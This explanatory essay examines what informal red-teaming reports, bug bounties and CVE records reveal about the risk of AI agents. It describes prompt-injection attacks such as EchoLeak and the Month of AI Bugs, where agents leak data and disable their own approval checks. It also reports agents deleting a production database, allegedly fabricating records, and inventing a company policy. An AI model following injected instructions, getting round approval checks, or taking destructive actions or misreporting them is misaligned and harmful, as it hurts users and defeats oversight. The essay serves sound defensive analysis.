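# What informal red-teaming reports show about the risk of deployed AI agents

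## Agents, prompt injection and how flaws become public

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on someone's behalf, for example by reading mail, running code or browsing the web. Companies sell agents for programming, office work and customer service. Outsiders red-team these products, which means they attack them to find flaws before someone exploits them. Much of what the public knows about the weaknesses of agents comes from informal reports, which are accounts published outside any controlled study, such as blog posts, write-ups of paid bug reports and forum posts. Many of these reports are careful, but how much they can show about risk depends on how agents work and how security flaws become public.

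### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot replies with text, and the user decides what to do with it. With an agent, software acts directly on some of the text the model writes. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, describes the process as a loop. The model receives a system prompt from the developer and a request from the user. It may fetch documents from a database, and it may work out a plan. Then it generates a tool call, a short text that names a tool and gives the values to pass to it. Software outside the model executes the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the loop starts again.

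That outside software is the harness. It supplies the tools, sets the permissions and runs any checks before a tool call is executed, such as asking the user to approve an outgoing email. The model and harness together make up the product. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate co-wrote with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, defines the system in much the same way. It includes tools, outside data, memory and planning workflows, each of which gives an attacker another way in.

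A claim that a model is vulnerable usually needs to specify the harness, because the same model might send email without asking in one harness and have no means of sending it in another.

### One stream of text

Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, hid a line in his LinkedIn profile asking any language model that read it to include a recipe for flan in its message. NDTV reported that he then received a recruiter's message containing a job opportunity and a full flan recipe. Mattis could influence the recruiter's software without having access to it, because the software read text that he had written.

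In indirect prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads, such as a web page or an email. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system. The developer Simon Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, credits the term "indirect prompt injection" to Kai Greshake and colleagues.

Prompt injection works because of how an agent's input is built. An ordinary program receives different kinds of input through separate channels. An agent, as Wang and colleagues explain, keeps the developer's prompt, the user's request and everything its tools return in a single context memory. Separators mark where each part ends, but they are also text, and the model processes everything as one sequence. Nothing in that sequence gives the user's words priority over text from a stranger's web page.

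Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website types database commands into a field such as a search box and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets the visitor's text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because they have no built-in separation between data and instructions. A model only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the text so far. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to rank instructions above data, or by marking the data as data. But David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, and suggests treating the model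 as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted assistant whom strangers can talk into using its authority for them.

A prompt injection that produces a flan recipe is harmless, but Willison argued that injection becomes dangerous when the system has tools. David C assumes that, in the worst case, an attacker could do anything that direct access to those tools would allow. He therefore wants fixed limits on what the system may do, enforced by something other than a language model, which would put much of the defence in the harness. If a stranger can manipulate any language model with enough effort, another example of a manipulated model adds little, and the more interesting finding is what the product then allowed it to do.

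### From discovery to publication

Security researchers had a routine for reporting flaws long before agents appeared. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the fix.

A researcher who gets an agent to do something it shouldn't might send the vendor a private report with a demonstration. Many vendors take such reports through a bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays outsiders for reports of flaws within its stated scope. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, recommends that the vendor reply within a set time, such as two to three business days. The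 vendor's staff then triage the report, checking whether it is accurate, whether the behaviour puts users at risk, and how urgent the problem is. They may refuse the report. If they accept it, they write a fix or reduce the risk another way, such as by changing a setting, and ideally let the researcher confirm that the remedy works.

A CVE and an advisory should follow. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for one known vulnerability, which security tools use to warn those affected. An advisory is a public notice from a vendor or project that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. The researcher tends to publish a write-up around the same time, on a date that the two sides negotiate. Customers are then responsible for installing the fix.

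The threshold for a CVE says a good deal about what a CVE means. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisation with the closest connection to the product, often the vendor itself, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. It should do so if it has "reasonable evidence" that the vulnerability exists and if the flaw is, or will become, public. Nobody has to show that an attacker has ever used it, and no fix need exist. The fact that a product uses AI may not be the sole basis for the decision. There are exclusions, though, and they matter for agents:

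- Behaviour without any security impact should not count as a vulnerability, which disposes of the flan recipe.
- Getting past a detection method that is inherently imperfect should not normally count either. On a plain reading, this excludes a demonstration that only slips some text past a prompt-injection filter.
- An insecure default setting should count, but a risk that an authorised user created by changing a well-documented setting should not.

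A flaw can fail to become public at almost any of these points. A researcher who tried for a week and found nothing will probably publish nothing. The vendor may judge a report out of scope. A bounty programme may bind its participants to secrecy, or the vendor may fix the flaw without mentioning it in the release notes, which is known as a silent fix. CISA advises against both practices, because customers are less likely to install a fix that nobody has described to them. Even a flaw with a CVE identifier may not be made public. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, an identifier can remain "reserved" with no public details, and a record can also be rejected.

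SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan, with help from two people at Johns Hopkins University, found that hidden instructions could make coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub leak credentials. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how the companies responded. Anthropic received the report in October 2025, rated the flaw critical, with a severity of 9.4, paid $100 in November and amended its documentation. GitHub first called its flaw a known issue that it "could not reproduce", then paid $500 in March 2026. Google paid an undisclosed sum. None of the three issued a CVE or an advisory, so a security scanner would not have warned customers on older versions, who had to rely on Guan's public disclosure.

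The Next Web attributes this partly to the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in agents. That explanation is only partly convincing, because the current CVE rules do cover AI products, and a researcher whose vendor won't request an identifier can apply to MITRE, the non-profit that issues identifiers when no one else will. But applying takes extra work, and a researcher who has already collected a bounty and published a blog post may see little reason to do it.

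Some informal reports never go through triage. A user whose agent has just deleted the wrong folder, for example, may post about it directly on a forum.

### Five questions about risk

Suppose the process works perfectly and a well-documented flaw comes out at the end. How worried should anyone be? That depends on five questions:

1. **Existence.** Does the flaw exist, in some version and configuration?
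2. **Reach.** Can an attacker get at it in a configuration that real customers use?
3. **Attempts.** Does anyone try?
4. **Success.** How often does an attempt work?
5. **Harm.** What follows when it does?

In an invented example, a company sells an agent that sorts mail and drafts replies. A researcher opens a test account and sends it an email with hidden instructions, and the agent forwards a message to an outside address. She records the version, the settings and the full log. The vendor reproduces the result on its own machines, and she publishes an excellent report, which establishes that the flaw exists.

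It is less clear how many customers the flaw affects. She had switched off the approval box for outgoing mail, and only the vendor knows how many customers do the same. She could see only her own mailbox, so she has no information about how often attackers try this. Her post describes the email that worked but leaves out the 39 versions that didn't, so readers can't judge the success rate from it. The leaked message was called "test 3" and was apparently written for the test, so the leak doesn't show how much harm a real attack would do.

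The researcher's report is equally consistent with a small expected loss and a very large one. The expected loss in a year is roughly the number of attempts against exposed customers, times the share that succeed, times the average loss per success. To use made-up numbers, 50 attempts with a success rate of 1 in 100 and an average loss of $400 give an expected loss of $200. With 100,000 attempts, a success rate of 1 in 5 and an average loss of $5,000, it is $100 million.

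### Existence claims and frequency claims

One sound report can establish an existence claim, the claim that a flaw is real in some version and configuration. A frequency claim needs a known denominator because it is about the rate at which attacks, successes or losses occur. The most common such rate in research on agents is the attack success rate, successful attacks divided by attempts, and its meaning still depends on what counts as an attempt and a success. Mattis's flan recipe supports an existence claim, but a screenshot of one message can't show how many other automated messages arrived without a recipe.

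A report of one successful attack doesn't show how often an agent gives way. If an agent resists 99% of attempts, a researcher who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of at least one success, and the write-up could look exactly like one for an agent that gives way every time. Failed attacks don't prove an agent is safe either. After 100 straight failures, a true success rate of just under 3% is still within the 95% confidence bound. Willison made a related point that when a filter stops 95% of attacks, the remaining 5% is the problem because an adversary will look for it.

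For comparison, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that earlier research had concentrated on whether injections can succeed, which left open how common they are on the web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. They also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. Both results have limits, because a search that starts from known phrases will miss injections in unfamiliar wording, and summarising a page is very different from running somebody's mailbox. But the paper states how many addresses and trials its rates are based on, so readers can judge whether those were the right things to count.

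An existence claim is still useful, and it is often all a vendor needs to decide whether to repair a flaw. But a hospital deciding whether to let an agent read its mail also needs the other kind of claim, which informal reports seldom supply.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the five questions. Case reports by researchers and users describe single flaws or failures in detail. They include the Month of AI Bugs, a series of disclosures from August 2025. Bounty and advisory records list what vendors accepted, paid for or made public. Replications test whether a second person can get the same result, on the same version or a later one. Benchmarks run a fixed set of attacks against several systems under the same conditions and report a rate. Public attack competitions have many people attack the same targets, and usually count the attempts. Measurements of real use, such as web scans and incident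 records, check for attacks and losses outside the laboratory. Changes that vendors make to code, default settings or documentation after a report are evidence of how seriously they took it.

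## Case reports by researchers and users

Informal reports on agents are best read like medical case reports, which each describe a single patient. A doctor who sees an unexpected reaction to a drug writes it up so that colleagues will recognise the next one, but the write-up doesn't estimate how common the reaction is. Similarly, each agent report covers a failure of a particular product, and how much anyone can learn from it depends on what the author recorded.

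### What a good report contains

A reader who wants to use such a report should look for six things:

- The product and its version. If the product runs only on the vendor's servers, there may be no version number to give, and the date of the test has to do instead.
- The configuration, meaning the tools the agent had and the actions it could take without asking anyone.
- The attacker's assumed access. Anyone can send a stranger an email, but few people can edit a file in a company's private code.
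- The number of tries, failures included.
- The demonstrated effect, separate from whatever the author thinks could happen. Leaking a file that the tester planted is a smaller result than emptying a customer's mailbox.
- The vendor's reply. The vendor can look at code and logs that the researcher never sees, so its answer is the nearest thing to a second opinion, although it comes from an interested party.

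A report that lacks some of these details can still support the claim that a failure can happen. The missing details matter more to customers, who can't tell whether they are exposed without knowing the configuration.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is unusually well documented. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's mail, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the start-up Aim Security, worked out how an outsider could use Copilot to steal data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's own account.

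The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email together with internal documents, follows the instructions, and writes an answer that makes the employee's browser send private data to the attacker. Aim got past all the defences Microsoft had put in the way, including a filter for prompt injections, another that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a list of sites from which the browser could load content.

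The best source on the attacker's assumed access is *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a later case study by two researchers at George Washington University. Reddy and Gujral assume that the attacker can send mail into the organisation but has no account there and can't query Copilot. They also assume that the victim has Copilot switched on and uses it at least occasionally, and that the email gets past the ordinary spam filter. An administrator can check whether each assumption holds at her own company. Reddy and Gujral took the attack itself from Aim's report, so their paper describes the same observation more clearly and shouldn't count as a second one.

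The attack that Aim called "zero-click" still depends on an action by the victim, though some readers took the term to mean otherwise. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, but does have to ask Copilot about something the email mentions, such as the rules on leave of absence. Aim's team therefore covered many everyday topics in one long email. Ravia wrote that this was enough to make Copilot retrieve it for questions about "various topics". He didn't say how many questions the team asked, how many of them brought up the email, or how often Copilot then obeyed it, so the number of tries is the only one of the six items that is missing entirely.

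Aim has given two different answers on whether a customer's settings could have prevented the attack. Ravia wrote that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have done so. On a separate Q&A page, Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the company attributed the exposure to Copilot's default configuration and added that organisations can set Copilot to ignore outside email. These statements could both be right if the option arrived with Microsoft's fix, and Reddy and Gujral mention reports of new options of that kind. But a customer trying to work out whether it was exposed in March 2025 would want to know which statement was true at the time.

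The severity scores are similarly inconsistent. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which reproduces the public record, lists a score of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NVD. Microsoft judged that the attack reached beyond the flawed component and could slightly affect the integrity of data, while NVD judged that it did neither. The field for the affected version contains only a dash, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and customers never install it.

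#### Did anyone exploit it?

None of those who commented reported any exploitation of the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, though they had very different evidence. A Microsoft spokesperson told Sharon Goldman of *Fortune* that Aim's report had let the company deal with the problem "before our customers were impacted" (*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, 2025). Microsoft also stated in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Aim wrote only that it was "not aware of any customers being impacted". CISA entered "none" under exploitation on 14 June 2025, three days after the flaw became public, and that entry remained when the record was last updated in November 2026.

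The evidence in these statements comes mainly from Microsoft, which had access to Copilot's logs but did not explain in either of its statements how it checked. Aim could only report that it hadn't heard of a victim. Still, probably nobody used EchoLeak, since no victim has come forward and Microsoft fixed the flaw before it was made public.

The GCVE page also lists a score for EchoLeak from EPSS, a statistical model that estimates the chance that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026 the score was about 7%, higher than for 94% of the vulnerabilities EPSS covers. This could easily mislead readers, because Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its servers eighteen months earlier.

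In their subtitle, Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the "first real-world" exploit of its kind in a production system. "Real-world" fairly describes the product, which thousands of businesses used, but the attack had no real-world victim. Its novelty is also debatable, since Willison (2025) considered it an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products.

#### What it took to find

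Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that his team had spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot, which gives some idea of how much work the attack would have taken a criminal starting from nothing. Microsoft then took five months to fix the flaw. It first tried in April, and in May it found further problems around the same flaw. Gruss said five months was "on the (very) high side" and thought one reason was the flaw's novelty, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

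Gruss also said that EchoLeak could apply to other companies' agents, and that he would be "terrified" if he were deploying agents himself. Aim was selling protection for agents at the time, but his argument has some merit because agents generally share the underlying weakness of processing trusted and untrusted text in one stream. However, EchoLeak was a test of one product, and finding out whether other agents were vulnerable to similar attacks required testing them too.

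### The Month of AI Bugs

Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, published many such attacks on his blog, Embrace the Red, in August 2025. He called the project the Month of AI Bugs and posted almost daily. According to its home page, Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), the project's purpose was to raise awareness of flaws in agents, especially coding agents, and to draw attention to vendors who had failed to respond.

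Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists the 29 posts in the series. They cover 15 named products, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft's GitHub, so citing the series as 29 vulnerable agents roughly doubles the number. More than half of the posts are about five products, with four on the coding tool Windsurf and three each on Amp, Devin, Google's Jules and Amazon Q. One post deals with research agents as a group, and the last demonstrates AgentHopper, an "AI virus" that Rehberger built as a research project.

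#### How he tested

Rehberger used the same method across products. He put instructions into something the agent would read, then looked for an action the agent could take without a person's approval and a way to use that action to leak data or take control of the machine. His later conference paper, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), formalises this pattern as the "AI Kill Chain". *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025), which summarises the first 15 posts, breaks the pattern into three steps: a prompt injection gets in, the agent becomes a confused deputy, and it calls a tool automatically.

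The third step, a tool call that runs without approval, causes most of the damage. If a person has to approve every call, that person has a chance to block an injected instruction. Rehberger repeatedly found calls that needed no approval. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, asked before running most commands but exempted a short list that looked harmless, and some of those could send data off the machine. Other products restricted the agent to approved web domains, but the list included domains where anyone can rent space.

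He found a worse flaw in Amp and GitHub Copilot. Both agents could edit the settings file that determined which actions needed approval, so an injected instruction could make the agent turn off the approval check and then do harm. The fault is in the harness. Better training might make a model less likely to follow the instruction, but the model could still change the file that sets its permissions.

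*Agentic ProbLLMs* sorts the causes into three design failures. Vendors relied on the model's own output as a security control, didn't isolate the agent enough from the rest of the machine, and in some cases included no step where a person could intervene. In some agents, the worst results were data theft that required no click from the user, takeover of the user's machine, and instructions that stayed in the agent's long-term memory after the session ended.

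The posts are fairly good case reports. They name the product and demonstrate an effect, and 18 of the 29 include a video, though the videos don't show how many earlier attempts failed. Willison notes that each post he read described the dealings with the vendor. In one case, another researcher, Elad Beber, had independently reported the same flaw, an ordinary programming error in how a file server from Anthropic checked which folders it could open.

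#### One tester, many vendors

The series makes it very hard to blame the problem on one careless company. Firms of all sizes had independently shipped agents that a stranger's text could redirect, and one person found the weaknesses using a method that worked across products. Attackers could presumably do the same, and reuse what they learned from one product on the next. These findings solidly support Gruss's suspicion that the weakness went well beyond Copilot.

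The series doesn't establish what share of agents are vulnerable, because Rehberger picked the products himself for a campaign about vulnerable products. If he had drawn 15 products at random and found a flaw in all of them, the result would have shown with 95% confidence that at least 82% of products on the market had such flaws. None of the 29 titles mentions an agent that withstood his attacks, and readers of the blog can't tell whether he came across any.

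The similarity of the flaws is also weaker evidence than it looks. A tester who searches every product for unapproved tool calls will mostly find those, and a specialist in another kind of attack might have found different flaws. The products share parts, too, and a weak component shared by two agents is closer to one finding than to two. Jules was open to invisible instructions because it runs on Google's Gemini model, and the settings that Amp and Copilot could change belonged to the same code editor, Microsoft's VS Code.

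#### Has insecure design become normal?

Rehberger's paper also argues, more broadly, that current practice increasingly treats insecure design as normal and shifts responsibility to users. He warns of a "normalization of deviance", a phrase the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, but the shuttles had returned safely, and the damage gradually came to seem acceptable. A vendor could make the same mistake if it shipped an agent that strangers could manipulate, saw no disaster, and concluded that it was acceptable to ship another.

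Some of the evidence fits Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance", which implies that a company has stopped noticing a risk. Willison counted an "alarming number" of cases in which the vendor had not fixed the flaw after 90 or 120 days. But he also said that most of the unfixed flaws seemed to be ones where a fix would have made the tool much less useful, a reason that has little to do with drift. A company that accepts a known risk in return for a more useful product may be making a bad trade, particularly if its customers bear the risk, but it hasn't necessarily stopped noticing the risk.

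Telling the two apart would require knowing how vendors reached their decisions, or at least comparing their products over several years, and a month of bug reports isn't enough for either. The complaint that vendors shift responsibility to users has better support, because outsiders can see when a vendor responds to a flaw by adding a warning to its documentation, as Anthropic did after Aonan Guan's report.

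### Accidents without an attacker

Rehberger and Aim were trying to make agents fail, but some of the best-known reports come from people who were only trying to get work done.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X. The agent deleted his production database, which held the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. Because he confirmed it, there is no dispute that the failure happened, unlike many other reported agent failures.

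Retellings tend to claim more. Nanda writes in *When Your AI Procurement Agent Goes Rogue* that the agent acted during a code freeze, after explicit instructions to change nothing, and then generated 4,000 fake records "to cover what it had done". Masad's confirmation of the deletion doesn't settle that last claim. Models invent plausible data for many reasons, such as filling an empty table so that a program will run, so it is difficult to infer a motive from the records. The agent's own explanation doesn't help much either, because it is also generated text and may have little connection with what produced the deletion. A timestamped log of the agent's tool calls would be much better evidence.

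The coding company Cursor had a milder accident in 2025. A bug was logging users out when they switched between devices, and a support agent called "Sam" told them by email that this was company policy. Users complained and some cancelled. According to astral100's *When the Help Desk Helps Itself*, Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell apologised on the forum Hacker News within hours, writing that there was no such policy and that Sam was an AI system that had made the answer up.

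That is about as full a confirmation as a vendor can give, but some users didn't believe it. They suspected that Cursor had tried out a real limit of one device per customer and blamed the AI when people objected. There is no particular evidence for this, but the suspicion shows a weakness in relying on the vendor's reply. A vendor that says the AI made something up may be admitting an embarrassing error or making an excuse, and outsiders can't see the records that would show which.

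Accident reports answer questions about reach and harm better than researchers' reports do. Aim had to infer what EchoLeak would do to a real company, and Rehberger's posts are demonstrations. Lemkin was a customer using the product for its intended purpose, so his case answers both questions, at least for him, and readers need not wonder whether he chose an unrealistic configuration to make the agent look bad.

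Accident reports are no better evidence of how often these failures happen. Estimating a rate also requires the number of ordinary sessions in which the agent had access to a production database and left it intact. Replit may know that number, but Lemkin couldn't. Users also rarely post on X about sessions in which nothing went wrong.

Accidents are still evidence about the risk of attacks, because they show what an agent has permission to do. An agent that can delete live data by mistake would have the same permission if it were following an attacker's instructions. For purchasing departments, Nanda recommends that the agent draft orders in a separate environment and that a person commit them. This limits the damage from both mistakes and attacks.

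### Tracing a $5 million fraud

The Next Web's article on the bounties that Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid describes "one documented case" in which attackers manipulated the memory of a company's procurement agent until it treated its approval limit as $500,000 instead of $10,000. The agent then approved $5 million in fraudulent purchase orders before anyone noticed.

The Next Web doesn't name the company, the agent or the year, and doesn't link to the documentation. The preceding sentence in the article is about research by Zenity Labs, a security company, so a hurried reader could easily credit Zenity with the story, although the article doesn't.

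The closest match is in *Top Agentic AI Security Threats in Late 2026*, an article by the security software vendor Stellar Cyber. In this version, an attacker spent three weeks sending a manufacturer's procurement agent helpful-sounding "clarifications" about purchase limits, until the agent treated orders under $500,000 as needing no human review. The attacker then placed $5 million in false orders across ten transactions. Stellar Cyber calls this a "real-world example from 2026" and gives no source.

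The figures don't quite add up, because ten orders each under $500,000 total less than $5 million. Somebody may have rounded them, but an investigator's report would normally list the amount of each order, and round numbers that don't quite fit look more like an illustration.

The article's dates are a bigger problem. A copy from 1 September 2026 cites research from October, November and December of that year. It also dates a $25 million deepfake fraud at the engineering firm Arup to September 2026, although the fraud took place in early 2024. Stellar Cyber's *Top Agentic AI Security Threats*, a teaser for the article on the blogging site Hashnode, has a post identifier that appears to encode the date 11 December 2025. If so, some version of the article may predate 2026, even though the article includes an "example from 2026". The simplest explanation is that somebody moved the years forward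 to make an old article look current, but that is a guess.

A third version comes from Hughes, a developer who sells reviews of companies' agents. In his post *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Agents*, the clarifications become a series of vendor emails, and he lists the story as one of several "documented attacks against production systems". In another attack on his list, an attacker files a support ticket asking an agent to remember a new payment address for a certain vendor's invoices, and the money goes to the attacker from then on. Stellar Cyber tells nearly the same story, with the same support ticket and payment address, but presents it as a hypothetical scenario, while Hughes reports it as a real event. Hughes's post has no date, so it isn't certain who borrowed from whom.

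The origin of the story is unknown. Nine web searches found no named company, first-hand account or court case, and the $10,000 limit seems to appear only in The Next Web.

The procurement case can't support even the claim that such an attack has happened, because the report gives no product, configuration or vendor who could confirm or deny it. The case may still be real. Companies that lose money to fraud often prefer to keep quiet, and a consultant who heard about it in confidence might have removed the names. The method is also plausible, since Rehberger showed that planted instructions can persist in an agent's memory, but that shows only that the attack was possible. The same objection doesn't apply to The Next Web's account of the bounties, which includes the names of the researcher and products, and amounts that the companies could dispute.

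A real fraud of this size would also have left many records. Nanda, who advises companies on purchasing systems, complains that security writers' examples tend to end when the agent places a fraudulent order, which is where an auditor would start asking questions. An auditor would ask which supplier record the agent used, who verified the bank details, whether anyone matched the orders against a contract, whether the goods receipt came before or after somebody approved the invoice, and which department's budget paid. A purchase order is only a commitment to buy, so $5 million in approved orders could mean a loss of $5 million or, if the accounts department stopped the payments, no loss. All three versions omit whether any money left the company.

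## Bug bounty and advisory records

A paid bounty is stronger evidence than the procurement fraud story, which spread so far partly because no vendor ever had to confirm or deny it. Someone at the company has read the bounty report, usually repeated the attack, and agreed to pay for it. The company mostly has an interest in denying the flaw, so its payment is good evidence that the flaw exists.

Companies that run bug bounties can be fairly strict in checking reports. Under its *Copilot Bounty Program*, Microsoft requires that a flaw reproduce on the latest, fully patched version of the product. It also asks for the ID of the conversation in which the flaw occurred, which presumably lets its staff look up what Copilot did. Under bounty rules dated 7 May 2026, Anthropic does not pay for a report too vague for its staff to reproduce the problem.

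A refusal to pay is much harder to interpret. The claim may be false, or it may be true but out of scope or already known. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws that share a cause, so five researchers who each have a working demonstration could produce a single payment. Outsiders hear about that payment only if the company or the researcher makes it public.

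### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026, alongside its existing bounty for security flaws. The new programme accepts problems that could lead to real harm even if they don't meet the usual criteria for a security vulnerability. This broader scope suits agents because an agent can follow instructions in a stranger's email even when its code is running as its developers intended.

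The main category for agents in OpenAI's bug bounty covers attacks in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent, such as OpenAI's browser agent or ChatGPT Agent, and gets it to do something harmful or leak the victim's sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time, which excludes an attack that works one time in five, even if the attacker could send it to a million people. OpenAI will also consider other potentially harmful actions by its agents if the report indicates "plausible and material harm".

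OpenAI's public bug bounty excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse. OpenAI gives the examples of rude language and information that anyone could find with a search engine. It handles more serious jailbreaks in private campaigns. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which took applications from April 2026, offered $25,000 for the first prompt that would get the model to answer five biological safety questions. The program's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

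There are obvious reasons to keep a working prompt of that kind secret. But a campaign with a fixed task and a known list of participants could also produce a count of the people who tried and failed, which blog posts almost never include. Under the agreement, the public will learn that number only if OpenAI releases it.

The choice of programme also affects how much a finding pays. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, an aggregator's summary, gives $7,500 as the safety programme's top payment. The security programme pays far more, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Since November 2026, a critical flaw in a core product, including the coding agent Codex, can earn a base payment of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one can earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI's staff may move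 a report from one programme to the other, so researchers have good reason to look for a conventional security flaw behind a hijacked agent, and perhaps to spend less time on hijackings without one.

### What Anthropic, Google and Microsoft pay for

In October 2025, Google launched a separate bug bounty programme for its AI products. Its abuse programme had previously covered AI flaws and had paid over $430,000 for them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. The $430,000 may include the Tokyo rewards, in which case nearly all of it went to invited participants at one event. Google doesn't break the figures down that way, but the possibility is a reason not to treat bounty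 totals as a measure of what the general public can find.

The stated maximum payments vary a good deal with the type of harm. These are the figures before bonuses and discretionary increases, with Google's as SecurityWeek reported them:

| Programme | Stealing data | Best-paid type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Google, AI products | $15,000 | $20,000, for altering a victim's account or data |
| Microsoft, consumer Copilot | $12,000 | $30,000, for flaws such as code injection |
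| Microsoft 365 Copilot | $8,000 | $30,000, for flaws such as code injection |
| OpenAI, safety bounty | $7,500 | $7,500 |

Microsoft bases bounty payments on the flaw's technical class, its severity and the quality of the report. Code injection, which lets attackers run their own code, is among the highest-paid classes. "Inference manipulation", Microsoft's term for manipulating a model's responses, earns at most $8,000. EchoLeak involved data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot, so a similar discovery would probably fall into one of the lower-paid classes.

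Eligibility also depends on timing. Microsoft ran its dedicated bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot from 17 February to 18 March 2026, and only for participants in a live hacking event. Someone who found a vulnerability like EchoLeak in June could still report it and might qualify for an award under Microsoft's standard policy. The consumer version of Copilot has a dedicated bounty all year, even though the Microsoft 365 version is the one with access to a company's mail and files.

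One of the few amounts listed in Anthropic's May 2026 rules is $100, which the company may pay for a report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation. The Next Web says Aonan Guan received the same amount for a flaw that Anthropic rated critical, although his payment predates those rules. Microsoft's rules for the 365 Copilot event exclude flaws that the company addresses only through documentation. A real weakness that a researcher persuades a vendor to warn its customers about may therefore appear in bounty records as a small payment or not at all.

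The companies also differ in how they treat new products. For the first month after a beta release, Anthropic classes flaws in the product as "non-core". OpenAI plans short campaigns with separate bonus pools for newly launched features. If OpenAI then receives more reports about new features than Anthropic does, the bonuses would be the first explanation to consider.

### How scope decides what enters the record

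GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has the most detailed rules of the group. Its coding agent takes on an issue (a bug report or request filed on a software project) and proposes a change for a person to review. GitHub knows that hidden instructions in an issue can steer the agent, and it pays for a report of this only if the report shows a concrete effect on security.

If an attacker hid the same instruction in three issues and got three different results, only one might enter the record as a flaw. GitHub wouldn't pay if the agent wrote insecure code and submitted it for review, because a person is supposed to catch the problem. It also wouldn't pay if Copilot suggested a harmful change and the developer accepted it, since in its view "the outcome follows from your decision". If the agent read a secret belonging to another project, the report would be eligible for a bounty and the case would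 be recorded as a flaw.

GitHub's position is reasonable as a spending decision, because its engineers can repair a failed barrier but probably can't make the model immune to manipulation.

Bug bounty and advisory records can mislead people who use them to judge risk, because they will contain few cases in which an agent did damage with permissions it was supposed to have. Some of the worst damage may happen that way. Replit's agent, for example, had access to the database it deleted. If an attacker's hidden text had caused a similar deletion inside a project assigned to GitHub's agent, GitHub might well have classed the report as ineligible prompt injection, even though the database's owner would have lost just as much.

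Anthropic makes a similar distinction for Claude Code. In one mode, the agent can edit any file in its working folder without asking, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on.

Companies may also stop paying for a type of flaw because they know it is common. Anthropic says it is working on a broad fix for ways around the prompt that asks users to approve commands in Claude Code, and that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. Microsoft likewise excludes patterns for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Johann Rehberger's most productive line of attack in the Month of AI Bugs was getting agents to act without user approval. If Anthropic's payments for such flaws later stopped, observers could easily conclude that the problem had been solved,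 even though the company had stopped paying because it was still working on a fix.

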